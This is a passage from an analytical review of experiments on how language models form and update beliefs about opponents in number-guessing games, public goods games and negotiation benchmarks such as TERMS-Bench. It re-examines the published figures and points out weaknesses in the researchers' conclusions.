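In the table, the 3-billion-parameter model has the smallest average error, 14.3, compared with 19.3 for the 14-billion model and 22.3 for the 7-billion model. This contradicts Natarajkumar and colleagues' conclusion that the larger models tracked the average more accurately. Every actual average is a multiple of 0.25, as it would be if it came from four whole-number guesses in a single game, so the ranking may be largely due to luck.

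The models tracked the falling average but mostly failed to predict its next fall. Four predictions exactly repeat the previous round's average: 70 for both larger models in round 3, and 38.75 and 26.5 for the smallest model in rounds 4 and 5. From round 2 on, the 14-billion-parameter model had a mean error of 22.6, compared with 21.7 for always repeating the previous round's average. From round 3, once there was a trend to extend, assuming that the average would keep falling at its latest rate would have given errors of only 7.5, 5.0 and 1.1.

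A June 2026 experiment covers many more models but reveals less about their beliefs. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) paired 23 open-weight models for five rounds of a two-player version. Players earned 100 points minus their distance from the target, so zero was no longer always the best guess. The best guess was half the opponent's number, so a guess of 10 implied that the player expected 20. After each round, the models also saw each other's number and reasoning. Across this game and three others that reward cooperation, pairs with more similar activations tended to do better. However, the researchers analysed total scores, and two models that both guess zero from the start get full marks without using the log to predict each other.

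### Does each model have a fixed level?

In his June 2026 study, Teo argues that a language model retrieves a level that its training associates with a category of game, and keeps that level for the whole game instead of revising its depth. He also argues that the level depends on the model's size. He varied five settings of Qwen 2.5, which make 360 combinations: six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, five sampling temperatures, two degrees of compression, base or instruction-tuned versions, and neutral, cooperative or competitive wording.

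In the two-thirds game, guesses fell with model size, as expected, across four of the six models (0.5, 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) at the three middle temperatures. Four guesses would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, so this is modest evidence. The 3-billion model guessed about 0.9 when compressed to four bits per parameter but 44.5 at eight bits, a difference that has little to do with strategy. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. That is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may reason from the top of the range instead of from 50, though Teo treats it as an exception to the ladder.

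Larger Llama models also tended to guess lower. Alekseenko and colleagues found that the models' average guesses against undergraduates were 53.0 at 1 billion parameters, 34.1 at 70 billion and 17.7 at 405 billion, although the 8-billion model guessed higher than the 3-billion one.

But Teo's models played the two-thirds game only once, so those results can't show whether they revise their depth of reasoning. His evidence on that comes from a ten-round game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so a selfish player contributes nothing. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less. In the data Teo used, their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose slightly, with the average increase at each model size between 0.13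 and 0.24 tokens a round.

Flat contributions are weak evidence of fixed beliefs. All four players were copies of the same model. If each expects the others to give 12 tokens and they do, there is nothing to revise, and even a player that updates perfectly will keep giving 12. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model what the others would contribute, it gave roughly half a token more for each extra token they gave, much as cooperative people do. The 1.5-billion model gave less than a quarter of a token more. Teo calls this a measure of depth, but it is a better measure of willingness to reciprocate, since a selfish player would give nothing whatever the others did. A fairer test would use opponents whose contributions change sharply halfway through. Teo's published prompts include a question about what the others will contribute next, and comparing the answers before and after such a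 change would show directly whether the belief changed.

Teo also told the models when they had reached the last round, and nearly all kept contributing as before. The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model gave more when the game had no fixed end, but it didn't cut back in a known final round. This supports the idea that it responds to the general kind of game and doesn't plan ahead. Teo notes that newer, larger models do defect in final rounds, so the finding may not hold for them.

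Even if Teo is right that these models play statically, their guesses would still fall in a repeated two-thirds game. A player who always guesses two-thirds of the previous round's average stays at the same level of reasoning while its guesses fall. The convergence that Lu and Kader and Lee observed is therefore not evidence against static play.

### How sophisticated do models think people are?

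Alekseenko and colleagues had five models repeat 16 classic one-round experiments, telling them each time who the other players were. Against undergraduates, whose own guesses had averaged 36.7, the models guessed lower, with averages from 2.8 for Llama 4 Maverick (2025) to 22.2 for GPT-4o mini (2024). The researchers conclude that language models expect more sophisticated opponents than people do.

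But a guess below the human average isn't a mistake. Two-thirds of 36.7 is 24.5, so GPT-4o mini would have done well. A fairer comparison is between the average a model's guess implies and the average people actually produced. Multiplying the models' guesses by 1.5 gives the following for three games with 18 players:

| Opponents | Actual average | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
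|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 37 | 24 | 33 | 33 | 22 | 4 |
| First-year economics students | 29 | 31 | 39 | 36 | 35 | 24 |
| Game theory conference audiences | 19 | 23 | 31 | 32 | 11 | 1 |

All five models overestimated the undergraduates' sophistication. Only Llama overestimated that of the first-year students, and three of the five underestimated that of the game theorists. So Llama clearly tends to overestimate people, while the other models do so occasionally. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because the prompts told each model that it had the same skills and education as its opponents. A model playing a first-year student may guess what it thinks a student would guess, rather than the best reply to that guess.

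The researchers also disguised the game as a television contest in which players put stones in a pot. Against the undergraduates, GPT-4o's average guess rose only from 22.0 to 22.6 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 16.2 to 17.0, so the low guesses don't depend on recognising the usual wording. Llama averaged zero in 10 of the 16 disguised games. A model could still recognise the game's structure under the new story.

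### Coherent choices in a single round

Inferring a player's beliefs from its guesses assumes that the player best-responds to those beliefs. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested that assumption in October 2025 with eight models, including o3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (all 2025). They used three one-round games: a number-guessing contest, the 11–20 game, and a six-by-six payoff table with no story, which they invented so that the models couldn't have memorised it.

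The researchers first removed the need to form a belief by telling the model how many steps ahead its opponent would reason, then checked whether it chose the best reply. Most of the reasoning models could do this even when the opponent reasoned many steps ahead. In the guessing contest, many of the failures were arithmetic errors, and accepting answers within 10 per cent of the correct number, instead of 5 per cent, often improved the scores noticeably.

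When the researchers left the opponent's depth open, most models stopped at level 3 or 4, well below the depth they had just shown they could reach. In 21 per cent of o3's runs and 37 per cent of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, the written reasoning went deeper than the final answer before returning to it. o3 typically played level 2 against humans but the equilibrium against another language model, an expert or itself. DeepSeek R1 played level 2 against humans, level 3 against a language model, and the equilibrium against experts. Playing a shallower level against humans is good strategy if the model can reason further but doubts that they will. Both the choices and the written reasoning support this explanation, which makes the evidence stronger than guesses alone, although written reasoning can omit part of the computation behind a choice.

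The models' step-by-step reasoning broke down when it could not settle on a number. In the 11–20 game, the best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, where the best reply is 20 again. The equilibrium is therefore to choose at random with particular probabilities. This equilibrium appeared in some models' reasoning, but those models still picked the same number nearly every time. Others chose a number that stood out, such as the top or bottom of the range, without considering the equilibrium. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.25 to 0.75 made little difference. Each model's rule of thumb was stable, but the rules varied across models, so a researcher who fitted a level of reasoning to these choices would be measuring a preference for certain numbers.

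In the simpler games, these models had beliefs that fitted their choices. That doesn't show that they would update those beliefs, because a single round gives them no earlier moves to learn from. The belief comes from the prompt and from what the model learned in training about how people or experts play. Suppose a model expects an average of 33 and guesses 22, and the average turns out to be 6. If it still expects 33 in the next round and guesses 22 again, it would get a perfect score on a test of coherence despite ignoring the result, because its choice fits its belief both times.

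Extending the experiment to several rounds would be simple. A model could be told that its opponents are ordinary people, then shown a log in which their average guesses are 2, 1 and 1. If it keeps playing level 2 from an anchor of 50, it is relying on the label "human" and ignoring the log. If its guess drops close to zero, it has at least used the log. Comparing its guesses across the histories that end on the same average could then show whether it did more than multiply the last average by two-thirds.

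## Learning the other side's limit from its offers

As a seller gets closer to the lowest price it will accept, it has less left to give away, so its price cuts tend to shrink. A buyer who knows how the seller concedes can work backwards from a few asking prices to the hidden limit. TERMS-Bench, the haggling benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, can test this inference because the counterpart is a program with known rules. If the counterpart is a seller with reservation price $r$, its next asking price is

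$$p_k = p_{k-1} - \lambda\,(p_{k-1} - r) + \varepsilon_k, \qquad \lambda = 0.12 + 0.28\,\kappa + s - c\,m$$

$\lambda$ is the share of the seller's remaining distance to its limit that it concedes, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise. Urgency $\kappa$ runs from 0 to 1. The stance term $s$ is +0.10 for a conciliatory seller, 0 for a neutral one and −0.10 for an aggressive one. The last term makes the seller concede more slowly when the buyer is conceding. In that term, $m$ is the buyer's average recent concession as a share of the price range, and $c$ is largest for aggressive sellers. The asking price never rises and never falls below $r$. When the counterpart is a buyer, the same rule applies in reverse.

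### Two price cuts without noise

Suppose prices run from 0 to 100 and a seller asks 90, then 84, while the buyer repeats the same offer. Depending on urgency and stance, $\lambda$ could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.50. After a cut of 6 points, the seller's limit is $r = 90 - 6/\lambda$, so by this rule alone it could be anywhere from 0 to 78.

The buyer holds firm again, and the seller asks 80. Without noise, each cut is $1-\lambda$ times the one before. The second cut is two-thirds of the first, so $\lambda$ is one-third and the limit is 72.

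The buyer learns less about the seller's urgency and stance from the two cuts. An aggressive seller can't concede at a rate of one-third, but a conciliatory seller with an urgency of 0.40 and a neutral one with an urgency of 0.76 would ask the same prices. As long as the buyer holds firm, further cuts won't help the buyer tell these two apart, because the rule adds urgency and stance.

If the buyer raises its offer by 5 points between the two cuts, the mildest version of the rule lowers the seller's rate by 0.015 if the seller is conciliatory, 0.025 if it is neutral and 0.05 if it is aggressive. The same three asking prices then imply a limit of about 70 for a conciliatory seller and 67 for a neutral one, so the buyer's concession has made the limit less certain.

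Noise causes larger errors in the estimate. Its standard deviation is 1, 3 or 8 points, depending on the kind of counterpart. If the buyer holds firm, the same arithmetic gives a limit of 78 when the third asking price is 81 instead of 80, and 54 when it is 79.

The seller's opening price and its refusals also give a little evidence about its limit. The opening price depends on the limit, but the program randomises how far above the limit the seller starts. A neutral seller of medium urgency that opens at 90 could have any limit between about 69 and 88, even before noise. The same seller always refuses an offer below its limit, but in the first of ten rounds it also refuses an offer 10 points above its limit about 57 per cent of the time. A refusal therefore multiplies the odds that the offer was below the limit, rather than 10 points above it, by only 1.8.

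### Thirteen models, 1,800 negotiations each

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 (all 2026), with GPT-4o-mini (2024) as a weaker reference. Each model played 1,800 negotiations of up to ten rounds, half as buyer and half as seller, and each side opened equally often. A deal was possible in two thirds of the negotiations, and in half of those the counterpart was unusually urgent. In the remaining third, no price was within both sides' limits.

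The counterparts came in six kinds:

| Counterpart | Reaction to the model's concessions | Messages | Price noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | mild | reflect its stance | 1 |
| Taciturn | mild | always neutral | 1 |
| Expressive | strong | reflect its stance | 3 |
| Strategic | strong | always neutral | 3 |
| Stochastic | moderate | reflect its stance weakly | 8 |
| Adversarial | very strong | always hostile | 1 |

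The program set the counterpart's price and tone, and GPT-5.2 then wrote the messages. Stances were equally common, except that 80 per cent of adversarial counterparts were aggressive. The tested models' prompts left out the concession rule and the kind of counterpart, and included only the last six rounds of history.

In each reply, the model reported its belief after giving its decision, price and message, so the report could not influence the offer. The model may still have formed the belief earlier in its reasoning.

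The table gives results for six of the models. The surplus share is the fraction of the gap between the two sides' limits that the model captured when a deal was possible. It is zero if they reached no deal. The other columns are average errors, and the overall error is the mean of the last three.

| Model | Surplus share | Overall belief error | Limit | Urgency | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
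| GLM-5.1 | 0.686 | 0.218 | 0.106 | 0.221 | 0.326 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.660 | 0.229 | 0.118 | 0.243 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.639 | 0.271 | 0.117 | 0.344 | 0.352 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.601 | 0.212 | 0.112 | 0.200 | 0.324 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.531 | 0.242 | 0.126 | 0.262 | 0.337 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.189 | 0.251 | 0.215 | 0.192 | 0.345 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest surplus share, 0.694, and an overall belief error of 0.222. Grok 4.20 had the lowest belief error of all 13 models but ranked ninth on surplus share, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked fifth on surplus share with the highest belief error.

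Grok's lead comes mostly from its estimates of urgency. It is no better than Claude Opus 4.7 on stance and hardly better on the limit, the belief that matters most for the deal. Among the ten models with a published breakdown, the rank correlation between low error and high surplus is about 0.47 for the overall score and 0.68 for the limit alone. Ten models with such similar errors are weak evidence, but the overall score looks like a poor guide to accuracy on the beliefs that help a model earn more surplus.

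The frontier models in the table missed the limit by 11 to 13 points on average, and GPT-4o-mini by 22. If limits were spread evenly over the whole range, always guessing 50 would miss by 25 on average, so the frontier models' guesses did contain some information about the limit. But the two limits are typically only about 25 points apart, and a miss of 12 is about half that distance. A crude rule, such as subtracting a fixed amount from the seller's latest asking price, might do as well, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

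### Why the error doesn't fall

Every frontier model's overall belief error stayed level or rose over the ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' beliefs don't improve as evidence arrives. That may be true, but the average could also stay level for two other reasons.

First, stance makes up the largest part of the error and may be hard to learn. Giving each stance a probability of one-third produces an error of 0.333, and the ten models' errors ranged from 0.324 to 0.364. The models named the right stance 39 to 46 per cent of the time, while always answering "aggressive" would be right about 41 per cent of the time because of the adversarial counterparts. Their reports therefore contain almost no usable information about stance.

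A perfect reasoner would also learn little about stance from prices. With 20 points left to concede, a conciliatory seller cuts its price by only 2 points more than a neutral one, and a difference in urgency can produce the same gap. In the versions with neutral messages, a stance error that stays flat could therefore be close to the best possible.

Tone is much stronger evidence with candid and expressive counterparts, whose tone reflects their stance. The program gives their messages a positive tone about 75 per cent of the time if they are conciliatory, 25 per cent if they are neutral and 2 per cent if they are aggressive. Someone who read the tone correctly and applied Bayes' rule would reduce the expected stance error from 0.333 to 0.24 after one message and 0.18 after two. Models whose error stayed level against these counterparts would be failing to use available evidence.

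That failure can barely affect the overall score. Only two of the six kinds of counterpart send such clear messages, and stance is a third of the score, so reading two messages perfectly would lower the overall error by only about 0.017. A better comparison would show the models' error in each round next to the error of the exact posterior (the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives), separately for limit, urgency and stance. Zhang and colleagues calculate that posterior but don't report how its error changes over the rounds.

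The second reason is that the mix of negotiations changes in later rounds, because easy deals close early and negotiations with no possible deal last longer. When a deal was possible and the model was selling and made the first offer, Claude Opus 4.6 finished in 4.4 rounds on average and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro in 2.1. The counterpart can't walk away before round 5, and it walked away in 31.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's negotiations. Since only a third of the negotiations had no possible deal, more than nine-tenths of those must have lasted at least five rounds.

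This change in the mix of negotiations could hide real learning. Suppose a model's error starts at 0.20 in easy negotiations and 0.30 in hard ones, with equal numbers of each, so the average is 0.25. If the easy ones then end and the error in the hard ones falls to 0.26, the average rises to 0.26 even though the model has improved in the negotiations that remain. Following only the negotiations that reach round 5, from their first round onwards, would remove this problem.

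### Supplying the belief, or the answer

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of each model's shortfall came from inference, uncertainty and control, using the interventions described earlier. To supply the exact posterior, they added a summary to the prompt every round: the average and 90 per cent range for the counterpart's limit, the probabilities for its urgency and stance, and a measure of how uncertain they were. The table gives each part as a share of the gap between the model's normal earnings and those of a computed reference policy:

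| Model | Inference: gain from the posterior | Uncertainty: further gain from the true type | Control: remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

The figures of −31 and 8 per cent follow from the parts adding up to 100. Zhang and colleagues read the table as showing that stronger models are limited mainly by uncertainty and GPT-4o-mini by control. Their reading of GPT-4o-mini's results is convincing, since even being given the true type barely helped it.

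The label "uncertainty" is less convincing for the Claude models. According to the paper's description, the reference policy doesn't have access to the true type either, and acts on the exact posterior. Claude Opus 4.7 received a summary of that same posterior but closed only 1 per cent of the gap, so unavoidable uncertainty about the type can't explain the other 99 per cent. However, the reference policy also had the counterpart's probability of accepting each price, and it received the tone labels directly, while Claude had to infer them from messages. Claude may therefore have failed because it planned poorly with probabilities, or because it didn't know the counterpart's rules.

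The negative control share fits this account, because a model that knows the true type can legitimately beat a policy that has to guess it. Zhang and colleagues point instead to the limited number of types and prices that their reference policy considers, which could also contribute. How coarse that approximation is remains unclear from the published settings. The possible limits are spaced 50 points apart, which would leave only two or three on a scale of 0 to 100, but an estimate of about 300 types implies about 20 possible limits. A coarse grid would make the supplied posterior less useful, which would make the inference share too low.

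A small inference share also doesn't mean that a model's own beliefs were nearly right. The posterior may be too vague to help, or the model may ignore it. A separate experiment, which revealed the counterpart's secrets one layer at a time, is more informative. The models were GPT-5 (2025) and GPT-4o-mini, and the figures are from games without messages:

| The prompt reveals | GPT-5: surplus share | GPT-5: belief error | GPT-4o-mini: surplus share | GPT-4o-mini: belief error |
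|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing extra | 0.558 | 0.240 | 0.201 | 0.249 |
| the counterpart's rules | 0.610 | 0.230 | 0.165 | 0.247 |
| also its kind | 0.608 | 0.225 | 0.141 | 0.244 |
| also its urgency and stance | 0.636 | 0.037 | 0.145 | 0.128 |
| also its limit | 0.967 | 0.026 | 0.182 | 0.006 |

Learning the rules raised GPT-5's surplus by 0.052 but barely changed its belief error, so it probably used the rules to choose better offers without inferring much more about the counterpart. Learning the counterpart's urgency and stance removed most of the belief error but added only 0.028 to GPT-5's surplus. Learning the counterpart's limit then added 0.331. A score in which stance is the largest component therefore mostly measures something that adds little to GPT-5's surplus.

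When GPT-5 knew everything else, its error on the limit was at most about 11 points. But with $\lambda$ known, one price cut from a low-noise seller is enough to estimate the limit to within about 4 points. GPT-5 may have failed to do that calculation, or its average error may come mostly from first rounds, when it had seen no cut. Splitting the error by the number of cuts seen would distinguish these two explanations.

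Accurate beliefs about the counterpart's limit did not help GPT-4o-mini negotiate better. When the prompt contained the limit, the model reported it almost perfectly but captured less than a fifth of the surplus, slightly less than it did without that information.

### Do messages help or hurt?

All 13 models earned a smaller share of the surplus against the two counterparts whose messages reflect their stance than against the two whose messages are always neutral. The difference ranged from 0.009 to 0.072. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models overreact to language, conceding too much to friendly counterparts and handling pressure badly.

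Results from the benchmark's own simple rules cast doubt on that comparison. A rule that concedes 10 per cent of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer can't use messages, but averaging its published results still gives a difference of about 0.039 in the same direction. A rule that concedes 1 per cent shows a difference of about 0.033, and one that concedes 30 per cent shows almost none. This is probably because each kind of counterpart has its own random draw of limits and other settings, so some kinds came with harder negotiations. All 13 models played the same draws, so their agreement doesn't rule out this explanation.

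A similar problem affects a second comparison. Ten of the 13 models earned less against counterparts driven mainly by their hidden type than against those that react strongly to recent offers. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the models failed to benefit from inferring the type. The largest difference was 0.029, but the 10 per cent rule, which infers nothing, also shows a difference of about 0.022.

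Removing the messages is a better test. GPT-5 played the same negotiations with and without messages, and its surplus share rose from 0.522 with them to 0.558 without them. Without messages, Grok 4.20 gained 0.042 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.006 to 0.079) and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.036 (−0.001 to 0.070), though for each of these two models the sets of negotiations with and without messages differed in size. Messages seem to reduce stronger models' share slightly, even though some contain good evidence about stance.

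### Opening near the end of the range

A player who makes the first offer has no earlier offers to learn from, so it bases its price on its own limit, the public price range and its general expectations of counterparts. In one negotiation, Claude Opus 4.6 was selling with a limit of 49.6 to a buyer who would pay up to 82.6. It opened at 88, came down in small steps and sold at 79, capturing 89 per cent of the surplus. GPT-4o-mini, selling with a limit of 30.9 to a buyer who would pay up to 51.6, opened at 90. It refused to lower its price and ended the negotiation after one counter-offer.

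The two openings are almost the same, and neither required a belief about the particular buyer. Opening near the end of the range is therefore a heuristic, but it can work well. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1 had the highest average openings as sellers, at 78 or more, and they also earned the most overall.

Prompt tuning supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues had an automatic optimiser rewrite GPT-5's strategy instructions based on the model's results in practice negotiations. Under the final instructions, the model was to make its first offer 20 to 30 per cent of the way into the range from the end that favoured it, concede in shrinking steps and accept early when an offer was already good. The instructions contained no method for estimating the counterpart's limit. The score also gave full marks for leaving without a deal when none was possible. On new negotiations,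 these rules of thumb raised the average score from 0.674 to 0.776, closing 38 per cent of the gap to a fully informed player.

If models took their openings from the ends of the range, widening it should make their results much worse. A second version of the benchmark roughly tests this with Amazon products. The typical public range is about $1,700 instead of 100 points, and most limits lie near the bottom, so the space between the limits shrinks from about 25 per cent of the range to 1.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before (0.710 against 0.694), but Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 0.604 to 0.492 and Kimi K2.6 from 0.597 to 0.498. The prompt also gave each product's usual price, so the stronger models may have sensibly anchored on that instead of the range, without learning from the counterpart's offers.

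The path from opening to final price could reveal more about learning. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues describe this path with an S-shaped curve and two measures, the timing of concessions and how rigidly a negotiator holds its position. They apply these to people and four language models, with offers made as bare numbers or in ordinary language, and with or without market information. The measures can identify a negotiator that follows the same schedule whatever the circumstances. To connect them to belief, a researcher would need to vary the counterpart's early concessions and see whether the model's later concessions change.

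TERMS-Bench provides some evidence that models negotiate by fixed habits. A model's average share of the surplus in completed deals varied less than half as much across the six kinds of counterpart as it did between models. But every kind except the adversarial one contains equal numbers of conciliatory, neutral and aggressive counterparts, so a model could adapt well to each individual and still have similar averages across kinds. Comparing a model's concessions across those three stances would test for adaptation more directly.

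### Having a procedure do the updating

In *Game-theoretic LLM*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 a workflow, a fixed sequence of reasoning steps, instead of leaving them to decide how to learn from offers. In negotiations where each side's valuations are private, the workflow requires the model to revise its beliefs about the other side's valuations after each action or signal. With the workflows, the models came closer to the best possible divisions of goods and were harder to exploit.

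If the set of possible valuations narrows under such a workflow, the procedure is partly responsible. The result shows that a model can carry out the steps when told to, whereas in TERMS-Bench the model must state a belief but chooses its own method. The two studies also use different models and negotiations. Hua and colleagues include Deal or No Deal, in which players divide several kinds of item, so an offer can reveal priorities as well as a limit.

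How accurately a workflow estimates the seller's limit depends on what it assumes an offer or refusal means. A simple workflow might rule out every limit below a price the seller has refused. This is correct if the seller accepts any price above its limit, but the sellers in TERMS-Bench often refuse such prices to hold out for more, so the rule would soon eliminate the true limit.

Forecasts of the next offer could be checked one round later, so they would test beliefs without access to the hidden type. TERMS-Bench doesn't include them. However, a good forecast may not require any belief about the limit. In the noise-free example, the seller asked 90, 84 and 80, and each cut was two-thirds of the last. Continuing that pattern gives 77.3, the same price that the concession rule predicts from a limit of 72. A more useful question would be what the seller will ask if the buyer suddenly raises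 its offer by 10 points. Continuing the pattern still gives 77.3, but a buyer who understands how the seller reacts would expect a smaller cut.

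## Learning the other side's priorities, and using them

When a buyer and a seller haggle over price alone, every pound one gains comes from the other. When they negotiate over several issues, both can gain if each gives way on the issues that matter little to them and a lot to the other side.

Suppose a car buyer and a seller still have to settle the warranty and the delivery date. The buyer values an extended warranty at 80 points and fast delivery at 20. The seller cares more about delivery, valuing slow delivery at 80 points and selling without a warranty at 20.

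| Agreement | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms halfway | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Extended warranty, slow delivery | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Extended warranty, delivery halfway | 90 | 40 | 130 |

Meeting halfway on both terms wastes 60 points. The buyer has to learn that the seller cares more about delivery than about the warranty to see this. If the seller also put 80 points on the warranty and 20 on delivery, every possible agreement would total 100 points, so no trade would help both sides.

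The buyer could also use its knowledge to take a larger share. Getting quicker delivery as well as the warranty would give the buyer 10 more points and the seller 40 fewer. But the seller will accept only if its limit is 40 or lower, and the buyer can't learn that from the seller's priorities.

*PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, notes that joint gains can also come from terms that both sides like. People miss even some of these gains. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 studies in which negotiators who wanted the same outcome on an issue failed to get it in one in five agreements. One reason is that people hide their priorities for fear of being exploited.

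### A car sale with ten terms

In May 2026, Cosentino and colleagues tested whether language models could use the other side's priorities when given them directly, without having to infer them. Two copies of Qwen3-235B (2025) negotiated the ten-term car sale described earlier. The researchers drew new random weights for each side in every negotiation. They scored a deal for each side by the weighted sum of its terms, rescaled so that 0 was the worst contract for that side and 1 the best. They gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to neither agent, one agent or both, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition.

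| Who gets the list | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing only the seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is only about 1.7 times its standard error and could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) in both roles, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. It is safer to conclude that informed sellers failed to benefit than that the information harmed them.

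The averages appear to cover only completed deals, because the standard errors are too small for failed negotiations to have been included as zeros. This affects the comparison because negotiations failed more often when only the seller was informed. If a failure counts as zero for both sides, the Qwen buyer's average goes from 0.57 to 0.56, so its gain disappears, while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. DeepSeek's buyers still gain under this method. However, the failure rates are noisy. The same uninformed set-up failed 13 per cent of the time in this experiment and 5 per cent in a second one.

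Buyers also did better than sellers when neither side was informed, but part of that lead comes from how the scores are scaled. Buyers could pay $20,000 to $45,000 for a sedan, and sellers could accept $25,000 to $55,000. A price of $35,000 puts the buyer 40 per cent of the way from its limit to its ideal price, and the seller 33 per cent. Even at $45,000, the most any buyer could pay, the seller is two-thirds of the way to its ideal.

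Information helped the two sides find better trades. In the second experiment, informing both agents cut the average distance to the nearest efficient contract (one where any change that helps one side hurts the other) from 0.084 to 0.053. The agents made some use of priorities to increase their combined total, as in the second row of the warranty example, but an informed agent did not reliably increase its own share.

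### What the agents believed

Cosentino and colleagues checked whether the agents had understood the lists by having a language model read each agent's written reasoning at every turn and extract the agent's beliefs about the other side. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important attributes and the right direction, such as "wants a lower price". Informed buyers' accuracy rose above about 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, while informed sellers improved more slowly. Uninformed agents did better than chance but were much less accurate than informed ones.

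The curves for informed agents mostly measure what the agents read in the list of priorities they were given. In one example, an informed buyer wrote before the first offer that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual servicing, all of which were on its list. The curves rise because agents mention more of the list as each term comes up, and because the score counts everything an agent has mentioned so far. They therefore can't show clearly when an agent drops a correct belief or learns something from an offer.

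Only the uninformed agents had to infer anything, and they could get some priorities right without learning from the negotiation. Every seller wants a higher price, so an agent can earn credit for saying so whenever price is among the seller's top five. Scoring only terms such as colour and interior, which agents can't guess from the other side's role, would test learning more fairly. The model that extracts the beliefs may also make mistakes. One uninformed buyer wrote about what "the buyer" wanted, meaning itself, and a careless reader could mistake that for a belief about the seller.

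These doubts don't explain the informed sellers' failure, because those sellers had the correct priorities available at every turn, whether or not their reasoning mentioned them.

### What concessions brought in return

Cosentino and colleagues next looked at how each offer differed from the same agent's previous one. They measured how far it moved towards the other side's supposed wishes ($c$) and towards the agent's own priorities ($g$):

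$$c = \sum_f \max(0,\, d_f\,\Delta_f), \qquad g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in a term, $d_f$ is +1 or −1 depending on whether the agent believes the other side wants more or less of $f$, and $\theta_k$ are the agent's own $K$ largest weights. When agents made a concession, their own gain was typically near zero or negative, and it tended to be lowest for the informed side when only one side was informed. The researchers conclude that the agents accommodate each other instead of trading.

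But a good trade can also score badly on $g$. Suppose the buyer in the warranty example opens by asking for the extended warranty and fast delivery, then gives up fast delivery and keeps the warranty. If the seller accepts, both get 80 points. With $K=2$, $g$ is −0.5 because the buyer's position on the warranty hasn't changed and its position on delivery has worsened. A negotiator that opens with everything it wants can only keep or reduce its demands, and $g$ leaves out the other side's next offer, which shows what the negotiator gets in return.

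The final contracts are better evidence that sellers made concessions without being compensated. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior sold at almost the same average price as sellers who got it, a difference of under $1,000.

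In 123 negotiations over sedans, the first price proposed strongly predicted the final price, while the weight each side put on price predicted it only weakly. Cosentino and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which the first number mentioned pulls later ones towards it. Models differ in how far they resist an anchor when price is the only issue. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), o1 as buyer reached a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases.

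The first price could predict the final price without causing it, because an agent that happens to bargain hard in a particular run may open high and then concede little. Setting the first price at random would separate this effect from anchoring. Either way, the weak link between the final price and the weights suggests missed trades, because the side that cares less about price should usually concede on it in return for something else.

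### Requiring a plan

Perhaps the agents had enough information to trade one term for another but needed a prompt to do so. In their second experiment, Cosentino and colleagues made both agents fill in a template before each offer. Each agent named one term to give up and one to request in return, then wrote the exchange as "I'll give them ___ IF they give me ___".

| Condition (Qwen3-235B) | Distance to efficient contract | No deal |
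|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, no plan | 0.084 | 5% |
| Uninformed, with plan | 0.095 | 5% |
| Informed, no plan | 0.053 | 13% |
| Informed, with plan | 0.058 | 20% |

The plans didn't make deals more efficient. DeepSeek-R1's distance fell slightly when both sides were informed, from 0.074 to 0.066, which is well within the noise. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15 per cent down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible exchange, but the seller's would have cancelled the increase in the allowance that the buyer wanted.

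The template allowed only one feature per side, and a ten-term contract may need larger packages. It also called for a new concession at every turn, which could lead an agent to give up terms it should have kept. The result is therefore evidence against this remedy, and weaker evidence that the models can't plan over several turns.

### Why the sellers gave way

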